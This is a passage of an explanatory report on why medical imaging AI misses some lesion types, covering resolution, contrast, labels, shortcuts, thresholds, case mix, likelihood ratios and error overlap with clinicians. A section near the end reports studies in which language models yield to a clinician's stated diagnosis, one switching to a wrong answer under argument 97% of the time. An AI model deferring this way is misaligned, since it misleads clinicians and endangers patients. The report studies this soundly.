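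*Impact of Input Resolution on Mammographic Mass Detection* (Buyukdemirci and Saritas, 2026) tested how image resolution affects detection, though only for masses. The researchers trained 18 detection models on whole mammograms at six sizes, from 512 by 416 to 1,600 by 1,280 pixels, and kept the rest of each model's set-up the same. They scored the models from 0 to 1, with higher scores for finding more masses with fewer false marks. Between the smallest and largest images, the median score for the smallest third of masses rose from 0.367 to 0.441, while it rose by only 0.007 for medium masses and 0.032 for large ones.

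Shrinking the images therefore hurts detection of small masses most. It can't be the only reason models miss them, because small masses had the lowest scores at every image size. The medians also come from slightly different groups of models, since the researchers dropped the weaker ones at each size. The effect of shrinking also depends on the data. *Exploiting Patch Sizes and Resolutions for Multi-Scale Deep Learning* reports that doubling the pixel size from 0.1 to 0.2 mm lowered the AUC by 0.028 on one collection of mammograms and by 0.105 on another.

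Transpara's results showed that calcifications are not inherently hard for software. In *Discrimination of Breast Cancer with Microcalcifications on Mammography by Deep Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2016) used separate software to outline the calcifications, then gave the calcifications' features to a model. The model classified lesions correctly 87.3% of the time from calcifications alone and 61.3% from masses alone. The lesion type a model handles worst depends partly on what its developers designed it to detect.

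### Low contrast and overlapping tissue

A mammogram flattens the breast into one picture, so tissue at different depths overlaps. Tumours and dense glandular tissue also absorb similar amounts of X-rays, so a mass can be barely visible. These effects are difficult to isolate in real patients, who differ in many ways at once, so researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration simulated them.

Wiedeman, Sarmakeeva and colleagues (2025), in *T-SYNTH*, placed artificial lesions in digital models of the breast and simulated X-ray images of them. The lesions were 5, 7 or 9 mm across, and their density was 1.0, 1.06 or 1.1 times that of glandular tissue. The same digital breast could appear with a faint lesion in one image and a dense one in another. Models trained on these images found large lesions more easily than small ones, and dense lesions more easily than faint ones. The training set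 had equal numbers of faint and dense lesions, so rarity can't explain why faint ones were harder to find.

The models also did worse in dense breasts, but this comparison is harder to interpret because the simulated dense breasts were smaller and the 9 mm lesions did not fit inside them. *Knowledge-based in silico models and dataset for the comparative evaluation of mammography* (Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues, 2023) reports similar trends in an earlier set of simulations, for a model trained on 410 real mammograms.

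Dense tissue makes the task harder for radiologists too. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a UK study from 2026, found no notable difference between AI and the first human reader at any level of breast density. Density therefore seems to affect the software and radiologists to a similar degree, and the software may still work less well in some breasts than in others. If both tend to miss the same hidden cancers, the absence of an AI mark gives only limited reassurance to a radiologist who sees nothing in a dense breast.

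Low contrast is a problem in other organs as well, for example with unpigmented melanomas and with serrated lesions in the colon.

### A fixed list of diagnoses

Many models choose from a fixed list of classes. A typical one gives each class a raw score, *z*, and converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / (exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + … + exp(*z*ₙ)).

The probabilities a model assigns to its *n* classes always add up to 1, even if the lesion belongs to none of them. A high probability means that one class fits better than the others, though it may still fit badly.

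*Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Young, Fernandez and colleagues, 2021) tested a model trained only on melanomas and moles. The team gave it images of actinic and seborrhoeic keratoses, which are neither. When the model classified these lesions as melanomas, its confidence was about as high as for real melanomas. The team also trained models with an option to abstain, but these rejected the unfamiliar lesions no more often than they rejected melanomas.

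Researchers sometimes remove unfamiliar lesions before they test a model. *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis* left out 2,047 of the 8,238 test images from the ISIC 2019 contest because they belonged to none of its model's eight classes. That is a reasonable way to measure performance on the eight classes, but the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform in a clinic where patients arrive with other lesions. Adding classes to a model helps only if the training data cover them. Google's model can name 419 skin conditions, but the main diagnoses in its training cases covered only 204.

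On mammograms, software that has no label for a lesion type may still find the lesion but give it the wrong name. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, radiologists could describe a lesion as a density, a distortion or a calcification, while the software had labels only for densities and calcifications. It marked several cancers that the radiologists considered pure distortions, and labelled them densities. A radiologist who adjusts their trust by lesion type should therefore use their own description of the lesion, since the software may have fewer labels.

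### Unreliable labels

Biopsies give the most reliable labels for training images, but doctors usually biopsy only lesions that look suspicious. Biopsies confirmed a little over half of the diagnoses in HAM10000, and the rest came from follow-up, expert agreement or microscopic imaging of the skin. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* (İsmail Mendi, Kose and colleagues, 2024) describes SLICE-3D, a collection of about 400,000 images that labels every lesion without a biopsy as benign. Any melanoma that no doctor suspected would be mislabelled, and a model would learn to call similar ones benign. Doctors probably overlook the less typical melanomas more often, so these errors would mostly affect the lesion types that are already difficult.

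*Effects of Label Noise on Deep Learning-Based Skin Cancer Classification* reports an experiment that changed only the labels. The researchers trained networks on 804 images of melanomas and moles, using either biopsy results or dermatologists' diagnoses as labels. Networks trained on biopsy results agreed with the biopsy 73.8% of the time. Networks trained on dermatologists' diagnoses agreed with the biopsy only 64.2% of the time, but they agreed with dermatologists' diagnoses 75.0% of the time. A test set with the same kind of errors as the training set can therefore hide this loss of accuracy.

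Labels can also be much less accurate for one type of abnormality than for another. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a public set of limb X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal". The "abnormal" label was on 92% of the images with fractures but only 60% of those with degenerative joint disease. A model trained on these labels had an AUC of 0.91 overall and 0.76 for joint disease. Joint disease is also subtle on an X-ray, so poor labels may explain only part of the gap. Rarity evidently matters less when an abnormality is easy to see, since the model's AUC for metal hardware, such as screws and plates, was 0.98 even though hardware was the least common of the three abnormalities the team examined.

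*Automatic labels are as effective as manual labels in digital pathology* found that models for tissue slides could tolerate scattered labelling errors in 10–20% of their training images, depending on the task, before accuracy fell. Errors concentrated in one lesion type are probably more harmful, because they all push the model towards the same mistake.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that accompanies a diagnosis in the training images but is not part of the disease. Doctors often draw on the skin around a lesion they plan to remove, so a model may learn to treat ink as a sign of melanoma. Young and colleagues cite research in which ink markings lowered a model's specificity.

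Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a more dangerous case in a model that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat pneumothorax by inserting a drain, and about 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set showed one. The model's AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Patients without a drain most need the diagnosis, because nobody has treated them yet. The two groups may differ in other ways, such as the size of the collapse, so the drain may not account for the whole difference in AUC.

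A model can learn a shortcut that people would not notice in the images, such as their width in pixels. *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound for Seven-Category Retinopathy* describes a set of retinal photographs pooled from several sources. The images of diabetic retinopathy were 1,024 pixels wide, while those of the six other classes were 512 pixels wide. A rule based only on width separated diabetic retinopathy from the rest with 99.98% accuracy. Developers could easily create the same problem by adding images from another hospital when they have too few of one lesion type.

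### One threshold for every type

A model can separate cancers from benign lesions equally well for two lesion types and still miss far more cancers of one type. Suppose malignant masses have an average score of 80 and benign masses 60, while malignant distortions average 60 and benign distortions 40, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. If a clinic flags scores above 70, it catches 84% of the malignant masses but only 16% of the malignant distortions. If it lowered the threshold to 50 for distortions, it would catch 84% of those too, with the same specificity as for masses.

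Real results can depend just as heavily on the threshold. *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases* examined 212 lesions that had led to a stereotactic biopsy, an X-ray-guided procedure that doctors often use for calcifications. The software rated 20 of the 39 cancers as elevated risk, 17 as intermediate and 2 as low. For these lesions, acting on both intermediate and elevated scores gives a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 24%, while acting only on elevated scores gives 51% and 83%. Radiologists who act only on elevated scores might conclude that the software can't recognise these cancers, even though it rated 17 of the other 19 as intermediate.

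Changing the threshold can't correct poor ranking. Han and colleagues found an AUC of 0.908 for lesions of moderate or high suspicion but only 0.685 for those of low suspicion. A threshold sets the score at which a clinic acts, but it doesn't change the order of the scores, so no threshold would make them as informative for low-suspicion lesions as for the others.

### Cases that the image cannot settle

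Sometimes a model does badly on a lesion type because the images don't show which lesions are malignant. Suppose one in five clusters of hazy calcifications is cancer, and nothing in the image distinguishes the malignant clusters from the benign ones. The best possible model would give every cluster a 20% risk, and it would have to flag all of them to catch every cancer.

In the study by Rikhye and colleagues, three dermatologists reviewed each case, and their disagreements give a rough measure of how ambiguous it was. When all three agreed about a clinician's photographs, the Google model was right 82% of the time and Stanford's dermatologists 92%. When all three disagreed, the figures were 63% and 62%. The similar scores on these disputed cases suggest that much of the difficulty lay in the photographs. They may also reflect a doubtful reference standard, because the "right" answer combined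 three conflicting opinions.

### How an overall figure hides weak types

Developers may overlook any of these problems if they look only at overall accuracy. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term "hidden stratification" for data that contain unrecognised subsets of cases, on which a model may perform much worse than its average. Overall sensitivity is a weighted average:

*S* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ,

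where each *w* is one lesion type's share of the cancers and each *s* is the model's sensitivity for that type. The table gives an invented example of a software update, with the expected number of cancers found out of 100.

| Lesion type | Cancers | Found before the update | Found after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masses | 70 | 66.5 (95%) | 68.6 (98%) |
| Calcifications | 20 | 16 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
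| Distortions | 10 | 5 (50%) | 4 (40%) |
| Total | 100 | 87.5 | 88.6 |

The overall figure rises by about one percentage point even though the model has become worse at finding distortions. Masses are seven times as common as distortions, so a gain of 3 points on masses can offset a loss of up to 21 points on distortions.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a milder version of this in a model for hip fractures. It detected 98.1% of 643 fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 that a radiologist described as subtle. Even if it had missed every subtle fracture, its overall sensitivity would still have been about 93%.

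Researchers can find the lesion types a model does badly on by labelling every type in the test set, or by having an expert look for patterns in the errors. They can also use an algorithm to group similar cases and compare the error rates. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple grouping algorithm on two datasets. It largely separated the chest X-rays with drains from those without, but it did not find the group of limb X-rays that the model did badly on. According to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), developers still often lack the information they need to define the groups that matter.

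### When the case mix changes

The weights in the formula depend on the patients, so a model's overall sensitivity can change when it is used at another hospital. Suppose the model in the table, before its update, is used at a hospital where 40% of cancers are masses, 30% calcifications and 30% distortions. Its overall sensitivity falls from 87.5% to 77%, even though its sensitivity to each type is unchanged. Someone who saw only the two totals might conclude that the model had failed to generalise, meaning that what it learned did not carry over to new patients.

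Google's skin model seemed to do worse at Stanford because the mix of conditions there was different. It was right 82.6% of the time on test cases from the same sources as its training data, but 73.6% of the time on photographs taken by Stanford's clinicians. Skin infections were more common at Stanford, while moles and inflammatory conditions such as acne and eczema were less common. When Rikhye and colleagues drew 500 of the Stanford cases in proportions that matched the original data, the model's accuracy rose to 83.6%. Stanford's dermatologists did no better on these cases (77.3%) than on the full set (78.7%), so the cases were not easier for everyone.

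The team also ran the comparison in the other direction. When they drew cases from Google's test data to match Stanford's mix, accuracy fell from 82.6% to 78.9%, about two-fifths of the 9-point gap, whereas the first comparison accounted for all of it. If case mix were the only difference, the two comparisons should agree, apart from chance. Some Stanford cases may also have been harder than others in the same broad category. Case mix probably explains a large part of the apparent failure, but the study doesn't show that it explains all of it.

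The team fixed part of the problem without retraining the model, by adjusting its scores to suit the conditions expected at Stanford. On the cases set aside for this test, accuracy rose from 72.6% to 76.8% for clinicians' photographs and from 69.7% to 77.8% for patients' own.

### What more data can fix

Collecting more images is the right remedy for only some of these problems.

| Cause | Would more training images help? | What else might help |
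|---|---|---|
| Few examples | Yes, if they show new cases of the rare type | Pretraining on other images |
| Shrunken images | Little, while the images stay small | Larger images or close-up sections |
| Low contrast or overlap | Partly | Another kind of scan |
| Fixed list of classes | Only for lesions that developers add to the list | A reliable way to abstain |
| Unreliable labels | Not if the new labels have the same errors | Biopsy or longer follow-up |
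| Shortcuts | Only if the new images break the link with the diagnosis | Removing the misleading feature |
| One threshold | No | Separate thresholds or adjusted scores |
| Ambiguous images | No | Biopsy, patient history or other tests |

Adding training images can partly overcome the problem of low contrast. Wiedeman and colleagues improved detection on real mammograms by adding simulated images to a small training set. The gain was clearest for some of the denser breasts, but results varied widely between runs. They also found that tomosynthesis, which produces a stack of thin slices through the breast, showed some simulated lesions that dense tissue had hidden on an ordinary mammogram.

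A hospital that gets poor results on one lesion type should check the threshold and the case mix first, because both checks use scores and diagnoses it already has. Retraining makes sense only if the model still ranks lesions of that type badly after those checks.

### Have large pretrained models narrowed the gaps?

Foundation models learn general visual features, such as colour, texture and shape, from huge collections of images before developers adapt them to a medical task. In principle, they therefore need fewer examples of a rare lesion.

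The Google study gives some support for this. The image-processing part of its model was pretrained on images from the web. Rikhye and colleagues retrained only the model's final layer, using the Stanford cases weighted towards scarcer conditions. Accuracy rose from 72.6% to 84.8% on clinicians' photographs and from 69.7% to 83.4% on patients' own, about as much as when they retrained the whole model. Pretraining reduced the retraining needed to adapt the model, although it did not prevent the original drop at Stanford.

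Pretraining helps less with the other causes. The pretrained models compared in *A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) take images of 224 to 518 pixels a side, so small calcifications would largely disappear before the model could use them. Buyukdemirci and Saritas list a score of 0.580 for pretrained mammography models and 0.709 for their best standard detector on the same 219 test images. The models also differed in resolution and design, so this comparison doesn't show that pretraining is harmful.

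Overall accuracy has improved. PanDerm, the pretrained skin model that Anriot and colleagues tested, clearly outperformed an older network. But gains on common lesion types alone can raise the average, and acral melanoma still appeared to be a weak point. GPT-5.2 also had trouble naming microcalcifications. Alarifi and colleagues recommend higher resolution and training aimed at calcifications, although OpenAI has released newer models since their study. To show that the gaps have narrowed, researchers would need to test older and newer models on the same cases and report results for each lesion type, with enough cases of the rare types to measure a difference.

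## How much should an AI result change the diagnosis for a given lesion?

Before seeing an AI result, the clinician usually has some idea of how likely disease is from the look of the lesion and the patient's history. The result should raise or lower that probability, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. An AI product's mark on a mass can make cancer the more likely diagnosis, while its mark on faint calcifications leaves a benign one more likely. Clinicians and software are often wrong about the same patients, but the usual calculation assumes their errors are unrelated.

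### Likelihood ratios

Let *D* mean that the patient has the disease, and let *T* be the AI result. Bayes' rule gives the probability of disease, and of no disease, after the result:

P(*D* | *T*) = P(*T* | *D*) × P(*D*) / P(*T*)

P(no *D* | *T*) = P(*T* | no *D*) × P(no *D*) / P(*T*)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(*T*). What remains is a rule about odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

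odds after the result = odds before the result × P(*T* | *D*) / P(*T* | no *D*)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, the factor by which a result multiplies the odds of disease. There is one for each possible result:

- for a positive result, sensitivity / (1 − specificity)
- for a negative result, (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

A likelihood ratio of 1 means the result does not change the odds of disease. In Larsen and colleagues' data on Transpara, a top score had a sensitivity of 83% and a false-positive rate (1 − specificity) of 10.1%, so its likelihood ratio was 8.2. Cancer was present in about 8 in 1,000 examinations, which is odds of 0.008. Multiplying by 8.2 gives odds of 0.066, or a probability of 6%, the same as the positive predictive value in their data.

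Researchers already use the method for other AI tests. *Accuracy of AI-assisted diagnostic tools for Schistosoma haematobium*, a review of AI-assisted microscopy for a parasitic worm, found a positive likelihood ratio of 7.6 and a negative likelihood ratio of 0.14. With these ratios, a patient with a 20% chance of infection would have a chance of about 66% after a positive test and about 3% after a negative one.

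A likelihood ratio transfers to a new hospital better than a predictive value because clinicians factor in the starting risk separately. But a ratio for "breast cancer" averages over lesion types, so it is too high for some lesions and too low for others.

### Two lesions with the same starting risk

Suppose a radiologist sees a mass in one woman and faint calcifications in another, and estimates a 10% chance of cancer for each. This is realistic for a mildly suspicious lesion. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites a centre where about 8.8% of the biopsied lesions in the lowest "suspicious" category were malignant. The error rates in the table are illustrative and don't describe any real product.

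| | Mass | Faint calcifications |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 20% |
| Likelihood ratio if marked | 18 | 3.5 |
| Likelihood ratio if not marked | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| Chance of cancer beforehand | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of cancer if marked | 67% | 28% |
| Chance of cancer if not marked | 1.2% | 4% |

Counting lesions gives the same answers. Of 1,000 such masses, 100 are cancer, and the software marks 90 of them. It also marks 45 of the 900 benign ones, so 90 of the 135 marked masses are cancer. Of 1,000 clusters of calcifications, it marks 70 that are cancer and 180 that are benign, so only 70 of the 250 marked clusters are cancer.

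The starting risk matters as much as the ratio. In the diagnostic sample described earlier, 89 of 92 spiculated masses were malignant. If the software failed to mark such a mass, a ratio of 0.11 would still leave a 76% chance of cancer, so a radiologist who sees clear spikes should biopsy the mass whatever the software shows. If a mass has a starting risk of 1%, a mark raises that to only about 15%.

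Real results point in the same direction as the invented figures. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) found that in a Strasbourg sample with many cancers, 29 of 121 AI marks on masses were false, compared with 105 of 121 on microcalcifications. Counts in a review by Martiniussen and colleagues allow a rough estimate for different kinds of calcification. With nine cancer-free examinations for every cancer, a mark on amorphous specks would mean a cancer risk of about 2%, and a mark on fine specks that form lines or vary in shape would mean a risk of about 70%. The 70% figure is almost certainly too high, because the cancer-free sample left out anyone whose examination either radiologist had found suspicious.

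Neither study gives true likelihood ratios by lesion type. Calculating them would require counting the benign lesions that the software left unmarked, and both teams examined only the ones it marked.

### Marks and missing marks

An AI mark shows the radiologist where to look, so they can decide what type of lesion it is and weigh the mark accordingly. Earlier mammograms probably help. In the review by Martiniussen and colleagues, the two radiologists rated 56 of 60 falsely marked examinations as normal when they could compare them with earlier ones, but only 35 of 60 when they could not. They knew that none of these women had cancer, so both figures probably overstate how easily a radiologist could dismiss a false mark in practice.

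The absence of a mark is harder to weigh. If the radiologist has found a lesion herself, she can still use the ratio for an unmarked lesion of that type. If she hasn't found one, she has no lesion type to choose a ratio for, and can only search for the cancers the software tends to miss.

In the previous section's invented example of a software update, distortions made up 10% of the cancers but 40% of those the model missed before the update. Distortions therefore deserve a larger share of the radiologist's attention in an unmarked examination than their overall frequency suggests.

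The absence of an AI mark is less reassuring in dense tissue and unusual locations. Reviewers blamed these for most of the AI's misses in the study by Woo and colleagues. Song, a co-author, advises radiologists to use AI to read faster but to stay vigilant about the areas it tends to miss, according to RSNA.

Previous surgery may be another such setting. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* looked at women who had had breast surgery or had a biopsy clip in place. Eighteen of them developed an interval cancer after a negative screening examination, and the software had marked the site of the cancer in only three. In seven others it gave an intermediate or elevated score but marked a different part of the breast. A clinician who looked only at the score might have counted those seven as successes. Radiologists had also read all 18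 examinations as negative, and such cancers are hard to see in any breast, so the study doesn't show that surgery caused the misses.

### When clinicians and AI make the same mistakes

Error overlap is the extent to which a clinician and a model are wrong about the same cases. Suppose a radiologist and an AI model each miss 20 of 100 cancers. If their errors are independent, the model misses a fifth of the cancers the radiologist misses, so four are missed by both. If the same cancers are hard for both, that number may be much higher.

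| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both find the cancer | 64 | 72 |
| Only the radiologist finds it | 16 | 8 |
| Only the AI finds it | 16 | 8 |
| Both miss it | 4 | 12 |

Each reader has a sensitivity of 80% in both columns, so separate accuracy figures can't show which column applies. Statisticians write the chance that two tests both miss a disease as

(1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂) + *c*,

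where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the sensitivities and *c* is the covariance, a measure of how far the errors occur together. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* uses this formula for tests that depend on each other. Here *c* is 0 in the first column and 0.08 in the second.

When a radiologist has found nothing, how much a missing AI mark should reassure her depends on how often the software misses the same cancers she does. Suppose she has cleared 9,000 healthy women and 20 women whose cancers she missed, so the risk of cancer among the women she cleared is 22 in 10,000. The software leaves 90% of the healthy women unmarked. The risk among unmarked women falls to 5 in 10,000 if the software's misses are independent of hers, but only to 15 in 10,000 if it tends to miss the same cancers.

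Shared false alarms cause a similar problem. The radiologist in the earlier example gave the mass a 10% chance of cancer because of features she saw, and the software may be reacting to the same ones. Its false-positive rate might be 5% for benign masses in general but 20% for benign masses that look suspicious to a radiologist. The likelihood ratio would then be 4.5 instead of 18, and a mark would raise the chance of cancer to 33% instead of 67%.

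#### How large the overlap is

*Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the four numbers for a real product. The study included 454 women who had already had cancer in one breast and then developed it in the other. Radiologists and Lunit's software both found the same 205 of the new cancers on the mammogram. The software alone found another 66, the radiologists alone found another 38, and both missed 145. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed only about 85.

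The software found 84% of the cancers that the radiologists found but only 31% of those they missed. Across all the women, the absence of a mark reduced the odds of cancer by nearly 60% (a likelihood ratio of 0.43). Among women whose mammograms the radiologists had cleared, it reduced the odds by only about 30% (a likelihood ratio of roughly 0.7, assuming a similar false-positive rate in that group).

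Some of this overlap is unavoidable because some cancers do not show on a mammogram. The hospital often used ultrasound as well, which helped doctors find cancers the mammogram had not revealed. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, 12 of the 19 interval cancers that the software had scored low showed no sign of cancer even when radiologists looked again knowing the diagnosis. Another kind of scan might reveal such cancers, but a better reading of the same image can't.

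Other cancers are visible but hard for everyone to detect. Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, tested two research models on 729 cancers from an Australian programme in which two radiologists read each examination. In about a quarter of the cases, the cancer had been visible at an earlier screening but neither radiologist had acted on it. The better model detected 83% of these cancers and 90% of the rest. These figures probably come from the later mammograms that led to the diagnosis, since the model did nearly as well on cancers that were invisible on the earlier images. The results suggest that the cancers radiologists failed to act on are also harder for the model, but they don't show how many it would have caught at the earlier screening.

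Clinicians' errors can overlap with AI's outside X-rays too. Hou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy*, asked 32 clinicians to judge the cause of patients' hoarseness from voice recordings and basic patient information. Before seeing any AI output, the clinicians were right in 55% of the cases that the model got right and 39% of those it got wrong.

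#### Where clinicians and AI differ

A second reader is useful in cases where its errors differ from the first reader's. Van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, collected 26 cancers, 15 missed only by Lunit's software and 11 missed only by human readers. Fourteen radiologists then described the images without knowing whether the software or the human readers had missed each cancer.

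The cancers that the software missed were smaller (median 9 mm) than those that people missed (median 21 mm). The radiologists described the visible lesion as calcifications in 18% of their assessments of the software's misses and 27% of those of the human misses, but chance could easily explain that difference. Van Winkel and colleagues suggest that people sometimes see suspicious calcifications and wrongly dismiss them as benign.

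These results are a weak basis for a rule about lesion types. Ten of the 11 human misses came from one hospital, and the radiologists often disagreed about what they were looking at. Many marks on calcifications are false alarms, and the study included only cancers, so it gives no reason to trust those marks more. It also left out cancers that everyone missed, so it couldn't measure how much the misses overlapped. The size difference is the firmest result, and it fits Woo and colleagues' finding that the software missed small tumours more often than large ones. If a radiologist sees a small, suspicious mass, the lack of an AI mark is weak evidence against cancer.

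#### Measuring overlap before using a model

Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that before adopting a language model for diagnosis, each hospital use its own cases to measure how often the model and clinicians get the same case wrong. Clinicians would record their diagnosis before seeing the model's. The hospital would run the model on the same information and compare both answers with a reference standard. It would then sort the cases into four groups: both right, only the clinician wrong, only the model wrong, and both wrong. The same audit would work for image-based software.

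In an invented example of 1,000 cases, Amoei and colleagues suppose that the clinician alone is wrong in 8% of cases, the model alone in 6%, and both in 1.5%. The clinician's total error rate is then 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, so the actual overlap is 2.1 times the expected one. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might reject a model if this ratio is above, say, 1.2.

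That limit seems too strict. By their own calculation, a pair with truly independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. A hospital that wanted a separate answer for each lesion type would need far more cases. The ratio is also a poor measure of how useful the model is. In the invented example, the model is right in 80 of the 95 cases that the clinician gets wrong, despite a ratio of 2.1. In the study by Jung and colleagues, the ratio was only 1.7, but the software found fewer than a third of the cancers that radiologists had missed. The share of the clinician's wrong cases that the model gets right is easier to interpret, as long as the hospital also counts the new errors that the model could introduce.

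### Language models that have seen the clinician's opinion

Mammography software analyses the image without input from the radiologist, but a clinician who consults a language model often types in a suspected diagnosis first, which can make the model's answer less independent. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested this effect using 61 published case records and 21 configurations of eight models. Each model listed possible diagnoses, either from the case alone or from the case and a clinician's list, and was instructed in both conditions to do its own analysis.

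When the clinician's list contained the correct diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 percentage points more often than when they worked alone. Some of that gain probably came from copying the list. When the list left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often on average. The drop was 30 points for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and close to zero for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

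In another experiment, the researchers argued with the models. When GPT-4o was wrong and they argued for the correct diagnosis, it switched every time. When it was right and they argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis, it switched 97% of the time. Its agreement therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.03, which made it almost worthless as evidence for the diagnosis. Versions of GPT-5 that reasoned before answering switched to the correct diagnosis in about 27% of cases and to the wrong one in about 6%, a ratio of roughly 4. These ratios are approximate because the two percentages come from different sets of cases. However, the GPT-5 versions also rejected nearly three quarters of the correct arguments when they were wrong.

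The cases were written descriptions, not images, and the companies have since released newer models, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones. But a clinician can avoid much of the problem by asking for the model's answer before giving their own opinion, as Lopez and colleagues recommend for the most compliant models. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial in which a model repeated every diagnosis on the clinician's list 48% of the time when it answered after the clinician, and 3% when it answered first.

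### When to act on the result

A probability doesn't settle what to do. The clinician should order further tests when the expected harm of missing the disease is greater than the expected harm of testing. If *p* is the probability of disease, *B* the harm that testing prevents in a patient who has it, and *H* the harm that testing does to a patient who doesn't, the rule is to test when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*,

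or equivalently when

*p* > 1 / (1 + *B*/*H*).

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) credits this formula to Pauker and Kassirer, who devised it for deciding whether to treat a patient when no further tests are available. The same algebra applies to deciding whether to biopsy a lesion.

BI-RADS includes such a threshold. According to Kaplan and Aydemir, it recommends follow-up after six months if the risk of cancer is 2% or less, and a biopsy if the risk is higher. By the formula, a 2% threshold treats a delayed cancer diagnosis as 49 times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

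In the worked example, the AI result changes the probability of cancer for both women, but it should change the decision only for the woman with the mass. If the software marks the mass, her risk is 67% and she needs a biopsy. If it doesn't, her risk is 1.2% and follow-up is preferable under the formula. The woman with calcifications needs a biopsy either way, because her risk is 28% with a mark and 4% without one.

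With these ratios, a mass that the AI did not mark would move from biopsy to follow-up if its starting risk were between 2% and about 16%. For faint calcifications, the range is only 2% to 5%.

A radiologist would still need good evidence before cancelling a biopsy because the software didn't mark the mass. The 1.2% figure assumes the software misses 10% of malignant masses. If it missed 18% of the malignant masses that look only mildly suspicious, the risk would be just above 2% and the woman would need a biopsy. This is plausible because cancers that look harmless to radiologists are often hard for software to detect too. Few studies include enough cancers of one type to distinguish a 10% miss rate from an 18% one.

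Clinicians can also have good reason to rely on a model more for one disease than another, even if it is equally accurate on both. Suppose a dermatologist examines one possible melanoma and one possible basal cell carcinoma. Each has a 20% chance of being cancer, and the software has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% for both types. A "benign" result lowers the risk to 3% in both cases. If missing a melanoma is 49 times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy, the threshold for a biopsy is a 2% risk, and she should biopsy the lesion despite the result. If a delay in diagnosing the slower-growing basal cell carcinoma is only 9 times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy, the threshold is 10%, and she can rely on the benign result for now and check the lesion again later.

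The same reasoning applies to treatment. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which doctors may treat even when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly. Doctors want to be nearly certain that a suspicious lung lesion is cancer before they give chemotherapy for it.

Developers can design software to reflect that missing a cancer can do more harm than raising a false alarm. The voice model that Hou and colleagues tested analysed each patient's recordings several times, usually seven, and named the most frequent diagnosis. A separate alert for cancer and precancerous lesions appeared if just two of seven analyses indicated one. The named diagnosis identified 26 of the 35 patients with these lesions. The alert identified 30, but specificity fell from 85% to 79%. Clinicians should therefore expect more false alarms from the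 alert than from the named diagnosis, but be more reassured when it doesn't appear.

Patients may also weigh the harms differently from their doctors. Djulbegovic and colleagues add to the formula a term for how much a patient minds the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease. If a woman minds an unnecessary biopsy twice as much as the 2% threshold implies, her own threshold is about 4%. If the software leaves the faint calcifications unmarked, the remaining risk is also about 4%, so biopsy and follow-up would be nearly equal choices for her.

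## Can clinicians be taught where a model fails?

To judge how far to trust an AI result for a particular lesion, a clinician needs to know how often the model is wrong about lesions of that type. A manufacturer or hospital could provide this information in a table, a set of rules or a short course. In experiments, some people have learned where a model fails and made better decisions as a result, mainly when its errors followed a simple pattern. Most of these people were lay volunteers doing non-medical tasks. In two experiments, doctors received only overall accuracy figures, which did little to improve their use of the AI.

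### What manufacturers disclose

In the US, FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) makes nonbinding recommendations about what manufacturers should include in applications to market devices that use AI. FDA issued it in January 2025 as a draft, which it still was in July 2026. The agency has put the final version on its "B-list" of planned guidance, which is for lower-priority documents.

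The appendices to the FDA draft include an example of a model card, a short standard summary of what a model does and how well it performs. A card helps with a particular lesion only if it reports results for that type of lesion. Accuracy by age or sex would not help a radiologist decide how much to trust the model's mark on amorphous calcifications.

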